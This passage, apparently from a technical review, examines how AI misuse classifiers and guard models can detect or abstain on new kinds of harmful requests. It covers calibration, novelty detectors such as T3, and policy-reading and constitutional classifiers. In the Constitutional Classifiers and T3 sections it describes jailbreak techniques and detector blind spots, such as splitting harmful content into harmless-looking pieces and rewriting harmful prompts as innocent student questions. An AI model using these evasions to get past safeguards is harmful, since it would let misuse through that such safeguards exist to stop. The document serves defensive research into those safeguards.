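All six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected most of this with temperature scaling, a method that became popular after Guo and colleagues recommended it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It adjusts every probability with one number, the temperature T. For two classes, take the probability of harm p and convert it to log-odds:

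d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Then divide d by T and convert back:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes choosing the T that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood on a fresh set of labelled examples. If the classifier makes no errors on that set, which can happen when the set is small, the best-fitting temperature is zero and the classifier becomes completely certain of every answer.

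Hu's fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a confidence of 99% becomes 68% and a confidence of 99.99% becomes 82%, so the second case still has the higher confidence. Dividing d by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so every verdict stays the same. It also doesn't change which cases have the larger absolute value of d, so the order of confidence stays the same. A team that reviews the least confident 5% of requests will therefore read the same requests as before.

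Temperature scaling is only guaranteed to preserve this order when there are two classes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images have confidences of 45%, 40% and 38%. At a temperature of 3, the second and third images swap places. Temperature scaling could therefore change the review order for a classifier that picks one of many harm categories, but nothing in the method moves new families towards the front.

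Temperature scaling changes which cases a fixed threshold selects. In the earlier example, a request with a score of 0.0005 fell below the review threshold of 0.002. A temperature of 6.2 would raise its score to about 0.23, well inside the review band. But it would also raise a score of 0.0001 to about 0.18, so nearly all harmless traffic would go to review as well. If the team can't read more requests than before, it will have to work through them in the same order as before.

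*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a fixed threshold matters when a small guard's uncertainty is used to decide which cases go to a larger guard. The aim was to pick the cases that only the larger guard would get right. Sending every case on which the small guard's confidence was below about 89% picked them with an average F1 of 0.35 out of 1. After temperature scaling, with the threshold unchanged, F1 fell to 0.26. A separate router, trained on labelled examples to read the small guard's internal activations, reached 0.50. Lee and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated small model cannot predict whether a larger one would get a case right.

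### Learning when to escalate

If one confidence score is an imperfect guide, an operator can combine several. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model, or meta-model, to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The language model answers with a single number that means "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The meta-model then uses three groups of features:

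- the probabilities of the possible answers, including the highest one, the gap between the top two and how evenly they are spread
- the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 and in five bands from very low to very high
- whether the model chose one of the two inconclusive answers

The meta-model is a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small so that overlapping features don't distort the result. It estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and the system sends the case to a person when that estimate falls below a threshold. Bachar and colleagues left out features from step-by-step reasoning because reasoning made the models more confident and less well calibrated.

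They chose the threshold on separate data to minimise a cost. If m is the cost of an undetected error and r is the cost of a review, their formula amounts to

cost = m × missed errors + r × reviews − m × caught errors.

They set r at about 0.64 of m. The last term gives the system credit for each error it catches, although catching an error only avoids a loss. This makes review look more attractive than it is. At this ratio, review is worthwhile under Chow's rule only when the chance of error is above 64%, but under this formula it is worthwhile above 32%.

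The main test used text that OpenAI had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. For GPT-4o-mini, the meta-model cost $38, compared with $132 for the best simple rule, which used the gap between the top two answers. The reported scores imply the counts below. The last column leaves out the credit for caught errors and sets the cost of one undetected error to 1.

| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
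|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap between top two answers | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 |
| Meta-model | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 |

The meta-model is still much cheaper than the simple rule, but only about 7% cheaper than having no reviewers at all. Compared with the simple rule, it avoids 183 reviews but misses 12 more errors, so the simple rule would be cheaper at these thresholds if an undetected error cost more than about 15 reviews. An operator in the earlier misuse example, where a missed harm costs as much as 500 reviews, would send more cases to review. The meta-model would probably still do better there because it ranks errors better. It scored a correct answer above a wrong one 93% of the time, against 84% for the simple rule.

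Stronger models benefited less from the extra features. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 90.6% for the meta-model and 90.5% for the best simple rule, so the fall in reported cost from $74 to $51 probably came from a better-placed threshold. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $37 to $22, but Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 gained nothing over the best simple rule.

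The text test also differs greatly from the conditions in which a new harm would appear. Bachar and colleagues kept only some of the correct decisions and a set number of wrong ones, so a sixth of the 900 test cases were errors. They did not hold out a category of harm, so the meta-model was trained to detect mistakes in the same categories it was tested on.

### Abstention labels that give a reason

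The two inconclusive answers are the most promising part of this work for finding new harms because they show an operator why the model is unsure. "Inconclusive evidence" means the content lacks something the model needs, such as a video's transcript, and Bachar and colleagues would send these cases to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" means the policy is unclear or does not settle an edge case, so they would use these cases to update the policy or retrain the model.

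Together, the two answers made up less than 5% of the data. Removing them from the meta-model raised costs, most clearly for two of the Gemini models. The answers therefore help predict errors, but this doesn't show that the reasons are correct.

Nobody tested "inconclusive definition" on a harm that the policy omits, and the design makes it unlikely to work there. The prompt contains definitions of particular concepts, such as violence, and the model judges whether the content matches each one. The model can only flag a definition as unclear if the prompt includes it, so "no" can be the correct answer to every question when the harm is outside the list. The meta-model would then learn to treat those answers as reliable, because its training labels follow the same policy. An operator could add a question about whether the content seems harmful in a way that none of the definitions cover,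 but Bachar and colleagues did not try this.

A study at Reddit supports asking about the policy separately. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, had a language model audit more than 193,000 moderation decisions. The auditor judged whether the written rules supported each decision and whether they could also support the opposite one. Ordinary confidence in the final answer was useless for this purpose because it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the moderation model agreed with the human moderators.

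The auditor's answers did depend on the policy. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from one Reddit community against three versions of its rules. The auditor found that 18.2% of decisions could have gone either way under the headings alone, 8.8% under short descriptions, and 7.4% under the full text, with examples and exceptions. The moderated content was the same each time, so the difference came from the wording of the rules.

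A signal like this can show a policy team which rules are too vague, but it is much less likely to reveal missing ones. As O'Herlihy and Català explain, removing a post requires a rule that forbids it, while approving one requires only that no rule does. If no rule comes close to covering a new harm, the auditor would probably find that the rules clearly support approval and give no grounds for removal, so it would not mark the case as ambiguous.

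## The case for a separate novelty detector

Confidence scores and questions about unclear rules both concern a choice between options already listed. Training teaches a classifier to tell those options apart, but not to give low confidence to requests that resemble none of them. People who favour a separate novelty detector therefore want a second signal that does not depend on the classifier's verdict.

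### Distance rejection

The idea entered the theory of the reject option in 1993, with Dubuisson and Masson's *A statistical decision rule with incomplete knowledge about classes*. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, Dubuisson and Masson were the first to reject outliers by putting a threshold on the mixture density, and they contrasted this with Chow's rejection of ambiguous inputs. The mixture density f(x) describes how common inputs like x are across all the known classes together:

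f(x) = Σ P(y) f(x | y),

where P(y) is the share of class y and f(x | y) is the density of x within that class. The rule abstains when f(x) is below a threshold.

Suppose a classifier receives a single number x for each request. For harmless requests, x follows a normal distribution centred on −2, and for harmful ones, a normal distribution centred on 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The log-odds of harm are then 4x, so the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)). With an abstention cost of 0.2, Chow's rule abstains only when x is between about −0.35 and 0.35. A distance rule with a density threshold of 0.001 abstains when x is below about −5.25 or above about 5.25.

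| x | Probability of harm | Density | Chow's rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000000003 | "Harmless" | Abstain |
| −2 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | "Harmless" | Decide |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | Abstain | Decide |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | "Harmful" | Decide |

The input at −8 is six standard deviations from the nearest class centre, yet the classifier's confidence is far higher for it than for a typical harmless request at −2. The odds keep growing with distance from the boundary, even where there are no training examples. The distance rule catches this input while flagging only about 0.06% of ordinary requests.

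If a new harm family sits at −3 instead, neither rule abstains, because the density there is 0.12 and the probability of harm is about 0.000006. Distance rejection therefore finds a new family only where ordinary requests are rare.

Distance rejection also doesn't distinguish harmful novelties from harmless ones. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) describes this problem with data from only two converters, one fresh and one worn to the legal emission limit. A half-worn converter is acceptable and one worn past the limit is not, but distance rejection labels both "unknown". The engineers could separate them because wear goes in one direction, so they marked out one area between the two known classes and another beyond the worn one. New kinds of harmful requests can't be separated this way because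 nobody knows in which direction they will differ from ordinary traffic.

Boatas and colleagues treated each area as an extra class whose members are equally likely to appear anywhere inside it. They show algebraically that this gives the same decisions as a density threshold within the area. Using a density threshold therefore means assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly. They concede that this assumption is wrong, and recommend learning the new class's real distribution once rejected cases have come in. They also suggest clustering the rejected cases to see whether they form new classes.

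### Combining novelty with confidence

A misuse classifier meets ambiguous requests as well as unfamiliar ones. Selective classification with out-of-distribution detection (SCOD) deals with both in one rule. It treats traffic as a mixture of familiar inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, and novel or OOD inputs, which come from another. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, minimise

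(1 − w) × Pr(wrong verdict on a familiar input) + w × Pr(any verdict on a novel input),

subject to a limit on the share of all traffic that the classifier rejects. The weight w sets how much a verdict on a novel input matters compared with an ordinary mistake. They prove that the best rule abstains when

A × (1 − max P(y | x)) + B × p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x) > C.

The first term is the chance of error from Chow's rule. The second contains the density ratio, which compares how common inputs like x are among novel inputs and among familiar ones. The constants A, B and C depend on w, the rejection limit and the share of traffic that is novel. The formula reduces to Chow's rule when B is zero, and only the density ratio matters when A is zero. Distance rejection is the case where A is zero and p_novel is the same everywhere.

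Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a similar rule from a slightly different problem. They require the classifier to decide at least a share κ of familiar inputs, and minimise a weighted sum of its selective risk on those inputs and the share of novel inputs that it decides. The best selector then ranks inputs by

score(x) = risk(x) + (ακ / (1 − α)) × p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x),

and abstains when the score is above a threshold. Here risk(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's verdict, and α is the weight on novel inputs. The result holds for any loss function that is zero only for correct verdicts, so a missed harm can count for more than a false alarm. In this version, nobody needs to know what share of traffic is novel.

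If α is 0.5 and κ is 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. The values below are invented.

| Request | Risk | Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Ambiguous | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Unfamiliar, but confidently scored as harmless | 0.0005 | 20 | 18 |

A threshold of 0.3 would send the second and third requests to review, while a confidence threshold would send only the second. The ratio can also be high where traffic is heavy, if novel requests are concentrated there, so it could in principle find the family at −3 that distance rejection missed.

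Narasimhan and colleagues also explain why confidence cannot replace the density ratio. Suppose that, among requests with certain features, 9.5% are harmless, 0.5% belong to a known harm and 90% belong to a new family. A classifier trained before the family appeared can choose only between the first two categories, so it assigns a 95% probability to harmless. It would assign the same probability if the new family did not exist. They prove that in some cases no confidence threshold matches the best rule.

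SCOD's objective penalises every verdict on a novel input, including a correct verdict on a harmless one, so even the ideal rule sends harmless novel inputs to review.

### Why familiar examples are not enough

The best rule needs p_novel, the distribution of inputs that nobody has seen yet. Could an algorithm learn a good rule from familiar examples alone, if it had enough of them? Franc and colleagues made this question precise. They asked for a sample size that depends only on three numbers (ε₁, ε₂ and δ) and guarantees the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

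- the classifier's combined risk is within ε₁ of the best possible
- the share of familiar inputs it decides is at most ε₂ below the required minimum

No algorithm can provide the guarantee for every distribution of familiar inputs and every distribution of novel ones, unless all the candidate classifiers have the same selector, in which case there is no choice of selector to make. The proof builds on a 2022 result by Fang and colleagues about out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

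In the one-dimensional example, the training data are identical whether the new family will appear at −8 or at −3, so the algorithm returns the same selector in both cases, even though the best selector for one is poor for the other. Adding a million examples of familiar requests would describe ordinary traffic better but would give no information about where the new family lies.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of novelty. A detector that relies on an assumption, such as that new harms lie far from ordinary requests, can still work when the assumption is true, but familiar data cannot show whether it is.

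Experiments with photographs show how much depends on this choice. One of the methods that Narasimhan and colleagues tested needs only familiar data. It puts an existing confidence score and an existing novelty score into the formula for the best rule. They tried two novelty scores, which summarise a neural network's internal features in different ways. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, the combination that used the features' L1 norm (the sum of their absolute sizes) beat plain confidence in all 17 comparisons. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the same combination did worse than plain confidence on all eight test sets, while the other novelty score beat plain confidence on five of them. A builder who had only the familiar ImageNet pictures could not have told which score to pick.

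### What unlabelled traffic adds

Live traffic can supply the missing information, even if nobody labels it. If a share π of live requests is novel, then

p_live(x) = π p_novel(x) + (1 − π) p_familiar(x).

Dividing by p_familiar(x) and rearranging gives

p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x) = [p_live(x) / p_familiar(x) − (1 − π)] / π.

An operator can estimate the right-hand side by training a second classifier to tell live requests from the original training requests. Where live requests are over-represented, new kinds of requests have arrived.

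Suppose a new family makes up one in 10,000 live requests, and all of it falls within a type that makes up one in 10,000 training requests. That type becomes about twice as common, so the density ratio there is about 2. If the family instead falls within a type that makes up 1% of training requests, it raises that type's share only to about 1.01%, and the second classifier would need millions of requests to detect the difference. A harmless change in what people ask about would have the same effect as a new harm.

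Franc and colleagues turned this into a method, POSCOD. An ordinary logistic classifier can give a probability arbitrarily close to 1 that an input came from the familiar sample. That is too high, because live traffic contains familiar inputs too. If the two samples are the same size and half of the live one is novel, the true probability is at most two-thirds. POSCOD imposes such a ceiling by adding a constant to the logistic formula. It learns the constant from the data, which also gives an estimate of π. The corrected formula is exact if the features of familiar and novel inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

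To estimate π, the method also has to assume that the novel distribution doesn't contain a scaled-down copy of the familiar one. This condition is mild for a harm family, since it holds if there is some type of ordinary request that the family never resembles.

In the ImageNet experiments, POSCOD had an average combined risk of 4.2% to 7.4% across five test sets, compared with 9.4% to 17.5% for confidence alone. The density ratio alone scored 12.7% to 16.7%, so both signals were necessary. On the SSB-Hard test set, POSCOD scored 6.4%, compared with 17.5% for confidence alone and 17.0% for the best combination that used a novelty score computed from familiar images. The gain came from the unlabelled mixture, as the theory predicts.

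These conditions were favourable, however, because half of the unlabelled images were novel and came from the same collections as the novel test images. Narasimhan and colleagues used a mixture with only 10% novel images, and their mixture-trained method still beat confidence alone on all seven test sets. This is encouraging, but 10% is 10,000 times the share of a family that makes up one request in 100,000.

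A further test drew the novel images in training and testing from different collections. The mixture-trained method then did worse than the L1 combination, which had seen no novel images, in seven of ten comparisons. Unlabelled traffic could likewise help a safety team spot a new family of harmful requests that has started to appear in it, but the team should expect much less help with families that appear later.

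### Trust The Typical

One recent detector for prompts relies entirely on the assumption that harmful requests are unusual. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that legitimate requests occupy a fairly compact region, and that attacks have to leave it because they exploit a model's weaknesses with unnatural language. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe text. It works in four steps:

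1. Three embedding models each turn a prompt into a vector of length 1. Prompts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that are close together.
2. T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other reference prompts. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many it falls inside.
3. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours in the batch of prompts under test. It records whether any safe reference prompt falls inside this ball and what share of them do.
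4. Four measures from each of three embedding models make 12 numbers. A density model, which T3 has fitted to these numbers for safe prompts, then scores how unusual the new prompt's numbers are.

The density model is either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe data. T3 needs no harmful examples at any stage. It is also fast, taking about 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch of 8 to 64 texts in one test.

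Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions for chatbots, and tested it on many sets of harmful text. They report the false-positive rate at 95% recall and AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The range for T3 covers its two density models.

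| Harmful text | T3, AUROC | DuoGuard (an ordinary guard model), AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.989–0.994 | 0.827 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958–0.968 | 0.824 |
| HarmBench (a range of harmful requests) | 0.758–0.810 | 0.801 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608–0.728 | 0.853 |
| XSTest | 0.580–0.679 | 0.842 |

On OffensEval, T3's best false-positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 51.7% for the Perspective API, the best of the other systems. T3's AUROC was above 0.99 for policy violations in computer code and in human resources. But on XSTest it was only slightly better than guessing, and an ordinary guard model did much better.

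The paper's false-positive rates are probably mislabeled and appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. One test used 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts and reported a rate of 4.35%, which is two of the 46 harmful prompts and does not match any whole number of the 250 safe ones. Another test used 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, and its rate of 22.17% is 133 of the 600. On this reading, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts while raising false alarms on 5% of safe prompts. That is still a strong result, but a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 requests.

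### Harmful content or unfamiliar style

In most of these tests, the harmful and safe texts came from different sources. The OffensEval texts are social media posts, and the safe texts are instructions to chatbots. A detector that only recognized social media posts would have scored just as well. To rule this out, the test would need harmless posts from the same source. The same problem affects the results on computer code, because a detector trained on general instructions might rate harmless code as just as unusual as harmful code.

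The test on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training and testing guard models, even rewards T3 for reacting to style. Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled "harmful" or written in an adversarial style, so T3 got credit for flagging harmless requests written in that style.

OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that look dangerous, comes closer to a fair comparison. Both groups came from the same benchmark, and T3 trained on 3,500 of the safe prompts. T3's best AUROC was 0.934, against 0.931 for DuoGuard. T3 can evidently detect more than a change of source, but it lost its large advantage over ordinary classifiers. At the 95% setting, the better version of T3 had an error of 22.2%, against 14.8% for Llama Guard 3.

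A further test was meant to show that T3 can detect disguised harmful requests. It used the 46 harmful prompts mentioned above, which a method called HILL had rewritten as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98, and Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the way such prompts express harmful intent is itself unusual. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, and included no harmless questions rewritten in the same way, so T3 may have detected the rewriting rather than the harmful intent.

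Results from simpler distance measures suggest that harmful requests may not be unusual. Other teams have added detectors based on Mahalanobis distance or perplexity to guard models. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of the data, allowing for how widely the data vary in each direction. When Ganguly and colleagues applied it to the embeddings of AdvBench prompts, its AUROC was 0.27, meaning that a harmful prompt looked more typical than a safe one 73% of the time. On XSTest, the AUROC was 0.23. This is probably because many harmful requests are short, plain instructions, much like those in the safe collections.

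The choice of embedding model also matters a great deal. For the same version of T3, the error at the 95% setting on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41% with a larger embedding model of 4 billion parameters and to 40% with one of 8 billion. Ganguly and colleagues stress that T3 still beat the other novelty detectors in that comparison. But as with the two novelty scores for photographs, an operator who has only safe prompts cannot tell which embedding model will make the next kind of harm stand out.

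### When a harmful prompt is alone in its batch

The last two of T3's four measures compare a prompt with the other prompts in the test batch. When Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 without these two measures on four test sets, its error at the 95% setting rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Most of T3's accuracy at that setting therefore comes from these comparisons.

The batch measures work because harmful test prompts lie close to one another. The ball around each one reaches its nearest neighbours at a small radius, so it contains few or no safe reference prompts. This depends on the batch containing other harmful prompts.

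Suppose only one prompt in a batch is harmful. The ball around it expands until it reaches k safe prompts. The safe prompts in the batch and the safe reference prompts come from the same source, so they are equally likely to be the nearest ones. The number of reference prompts inside the ball therefore has exactly the same probability distribution as for a safe prompt, however strange the harmful prompt is, and neither batch measure indicates that it is harmful.

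Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 inside a live system with batches of 32 requests. If 0.1% of requests in real traffic are harmful, a harmful request would be the only harmful one in its batch about 97% of the time.

A larger batch would contain more harmful prompts, but they would still be a small share of it. The paper's own theory allows a rough calculation. In a large batch, the chance that a prompt's ball contains at least one safe reference prompt is about

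1 − e^(−λkr),

where λ is the number of reference prompts divided by the number of test prompts, and r is the density of safe prompts at that point divided by the density of the whole batch there. Take λ = 1 and k = 5, and suppose that harmful prompts are concentrated where they are 1,000 times as dense as safe ones.

| Harmful share of the batch | Harmful prompts with a safe reference prompt in the ball | Safe prompts with one |
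|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 99.3% |
| 0.001% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

This measure separates the two groups almost perfectly when half of the batch is harmful. Most of that separation is gone when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and almost none remains at one in 100,000.

T3 would then depend on its first two measures, which compare a prompt only with the safe reference set. Using only those, its error rates were 21% to 35%. If these are false-positive rates, as the paper states, catching 95 of the 100 harmful requests in the earlier example would produce 21,000 to 35,000 false alarms. If they are miss rates, T3 would miss 21 to 35 of the 100 and raise about 5,000 false alarms. Both estimates assume that the harmful requests differ from ordinary traffic as much as those in these test sets do.

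An operator could recover some of the lost signal by batching requests so that members of a new family are likely to appear together, for example by account or by week. The detector would then pick out unusual batches, even though each request in them might look ordinary by itself.

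## The case for broad training and quick updates instead of abstention

Batching and distance measures help only if a new family stands out from ordinary traffic. Some people would rather improve the classifier's scores. In the earlier example, a request from a new family scored 0.0005 and passed without review. A classifier that scored it at 0.95 would have flagged it without a reviewer or a novelty detector.

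Supporters of this view expect a model with a broad understanding of harm, or one that rereads the written policy for each request, to recognise most new families of harmful requests without any examples of them. They expect developers to patch the rest within hours by adding a line to the policy or training on a handful of examples. If they are right on both points, paying people to read uncertain requests adds delay and intrudes on privacy for little gain.

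### Reading the policy afresh

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy as input, so the policy's rules can apply to things that did not exist during training. A ban on unauthorised copies would cover the pirated lesson packs from the earlier example on the day they went on sale. OpenAI reports that this approach does especially well when a harm is emerging or changing, and when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier.

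OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and says it can update the policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts this at hours instead of weeks, but OpenAI gives no figure. OpenAI also often launches new models under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, which gives some protection before anyone knows what to look for.

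Models still make mistakes when they apply a written policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy would be higher. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% overall would mean about 93% on each policy.

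Later guards are trained directly for this skill. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses 10,939 training examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples keep the recorded events the same but change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, so a model that has only memorised which actions are usually unsafe will get some of them wrong. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard with more than 80 default types of risk, which operators can adapt. The guard in *RePolicy* (2026) reads short descriptions of the policies in a library, then reads in full those that seem to apply.

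All these guards depend on the rules they receive. SingGuard must base each decision on the active rules, and RePolicy's guard has no suitable option if no description fits the request. A new policy line also has no effect on requests that OpenAI's fast first-stage classifiers don't pass on to Safety Reasoner.

Training on some policies may not help much with others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to a small guard's training data raised the guard's score on a policy benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26. But those policies came from the same benchmark's training set, and the gains on two other benchmarks were minor. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test a guard under one fixed policy, so the tests do not show how the guard performs when the definition of harm changes.

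Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *POLY-GUARD* that a guard system can detect some kinds of harm much better than others. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policies in eight domains, and used language models to write examples that broke each rule, along with similar but harmless ones. Of the 19 guard systems they tested, Llama Guard 4 caught 60% of harmful examples for online communities but less than 4% of those that broke rules from the EU's AI Act or its data protection law. The smaller Granite Guardian model was more consistent, with recall between 55% and 90%. However, its F1 score for messaging platforms implies that it also flagged nearly half of the harmless examples there, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

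### Training data generated from written rules

Developers can also turn a written rule into training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic does this:

1. Developers write a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless.
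2. A language model without safety training writes requests of each kind, and replies to them.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and combines them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.
4. Developers fine-tune a classifier on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Extending the classifier to a new area takes only a new constitution, so developers don't have to wait for a user to send a harmful request. Sharma and colleagues first used a constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained improved classifiers on one for chemical weapons alone. They tested the improved classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from the training data. The system blocked 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations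 rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the classifiers can recognise a known harm in a new form. But all the attempts sought information about chemical weapons, which the constitution covered in detail, so the test did not include any harm the constitution omits. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar method in which developers divide each broad area into narrow subcategories. Rare risks then get their own examples, but only if the developers thought of them before generating the data.

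New forms of attack can also require changes to a classifier's design as well as new data. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers got past the earlier classifiers by splitting harmful content into harmless-looking pieces or disguising the model's replies. The old system judged requests and replies separately, so the developers switched to a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but with so few cases, a result at least this favourable would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally robust. After further changes, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

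### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes a defense that starts with attacks somebody has already seen. When developers observe a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it, and the developers train a classifier on them. With just one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240. On attacks that differed from the examples, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15.

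In a related step for Constitutional Classifiers, a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks for the training data. *MAC* (2026) applies a similar idea to rules for finding private information in text. One AI agent reviewed a sample of missed and wrongly marked cases, then proposed a single new rule to correct them.

These methods can make good use of a few known mistakes, but someone has to find those mistakes first. Peng and colleagues also tested new ways of asking for known harms. For a new kind of harm, variations on one example might cover only some of the possible requests.

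### Four topics removed from training

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested whether a guard can recognise harmful topics that were absent from its training data. They trained a small guard called LEG on WildGuardMix, then trained a second version without examples from four randomly chosen topics. Both versions labelled prompts only as safe or unsafe.

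WildGuardMix has topic labels only for harmful prompts, so the test set for each topic probably contains no harmless ones. If so, there can be no false alarms, and recall R can be calculated from F1 = 2R / (1 + R), with both as fractions. The last two columns use this formula.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Recall, topic in training | Recall, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
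| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |

The first three results are good evidence for broad training. The guard caught about four in five fraud prompts without training on any examples labelled as fraud. But the training data still included related topics, such as harm caused by spreading misinformation, which is very close to the disinformation topic that Islam and Surdeanu removed.

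When copyright was left out of training, the guard went from missing about a quarter of the copyright prompts to missing more than half. Islam and Surdeanu call the resulting F1 score of 62.2 "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but the recall is much less reassuring. The test was probably small, since the two copyright scores are consistent with a set of 31 prompts, of which the guard would have caught 24 with the topic in training and 14 without it.

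Copyright may be harder because these requests rarely contain threatening words. Asking for the full text of a novel is a violation only if it is still under copyright. LEG also marks the words that explain its verdict. Its F1 on this task was only 47.7 for copyright prompts, the lowest of 14 categories, even though its training data included copyright. Broad training is therefore likely to help most with new families whose wording resembles that of known harms, and may help much less when the harm depends on facts outside the text.

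Islam and Surdeanu do not report how confident the guard was about the copyright prompts it missed, so it is unclear whether abstention would have sent those prompts to review.

### Adding a module for each new threat

Developers can also add a module to cover a gap. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) first built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, with labels for 15 categories of harm. Three language models labelled every conversation, and people settled the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed.

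The guard RouteGuard uses a router to send each conversation to one or more of five specialist models, including one for cybersecurity and one for physical harm. To cover a new threat, developers train another specialist, leave the existing ones unchanged and update the router on a 20% sample of data from all domains.

Mo and colleagues simulated emerging threats by introducing the five domains one after another. An ordinary guard fine-tuned on each new domain in turn became worse at identifying the categories of harm, while RouteGuard kept more of its earlier performance. This matters for quick updates because a patch for one harm can otherwise weaken protection against others. However, the "emerging" threats were established categories with plenty of labelled data. Even the AI agent safety domain had at least 629 harmful examples, far more than developers would have when a new family first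 appears.

RouteGuard is also likely to pass a new family until somebody adds a specialist for it. The router learns to send safe conversations to no specialist at all, and each specialist learns to output "none" for harms outside its domain. If every specialist that receives a conversation outputs "none", the system labels it "safe".

Both models did worse even on familiar kinds of harm when the conversations came from new sources. On harmful conversations from two datasets outside the training data, the largest RouteGuard model's F1 for naming the categories of harm fell from 72.2 to 53.0. The F1 of the largest Qwen3Guard model, which Mo and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same data, fell much further, from 71.8 to 23.1. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not cover rapidly emerging types of threat.

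### How guards do on newly written prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found much larger drops than Islam and Surdeanu did. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work, such as research or corporate security testing.

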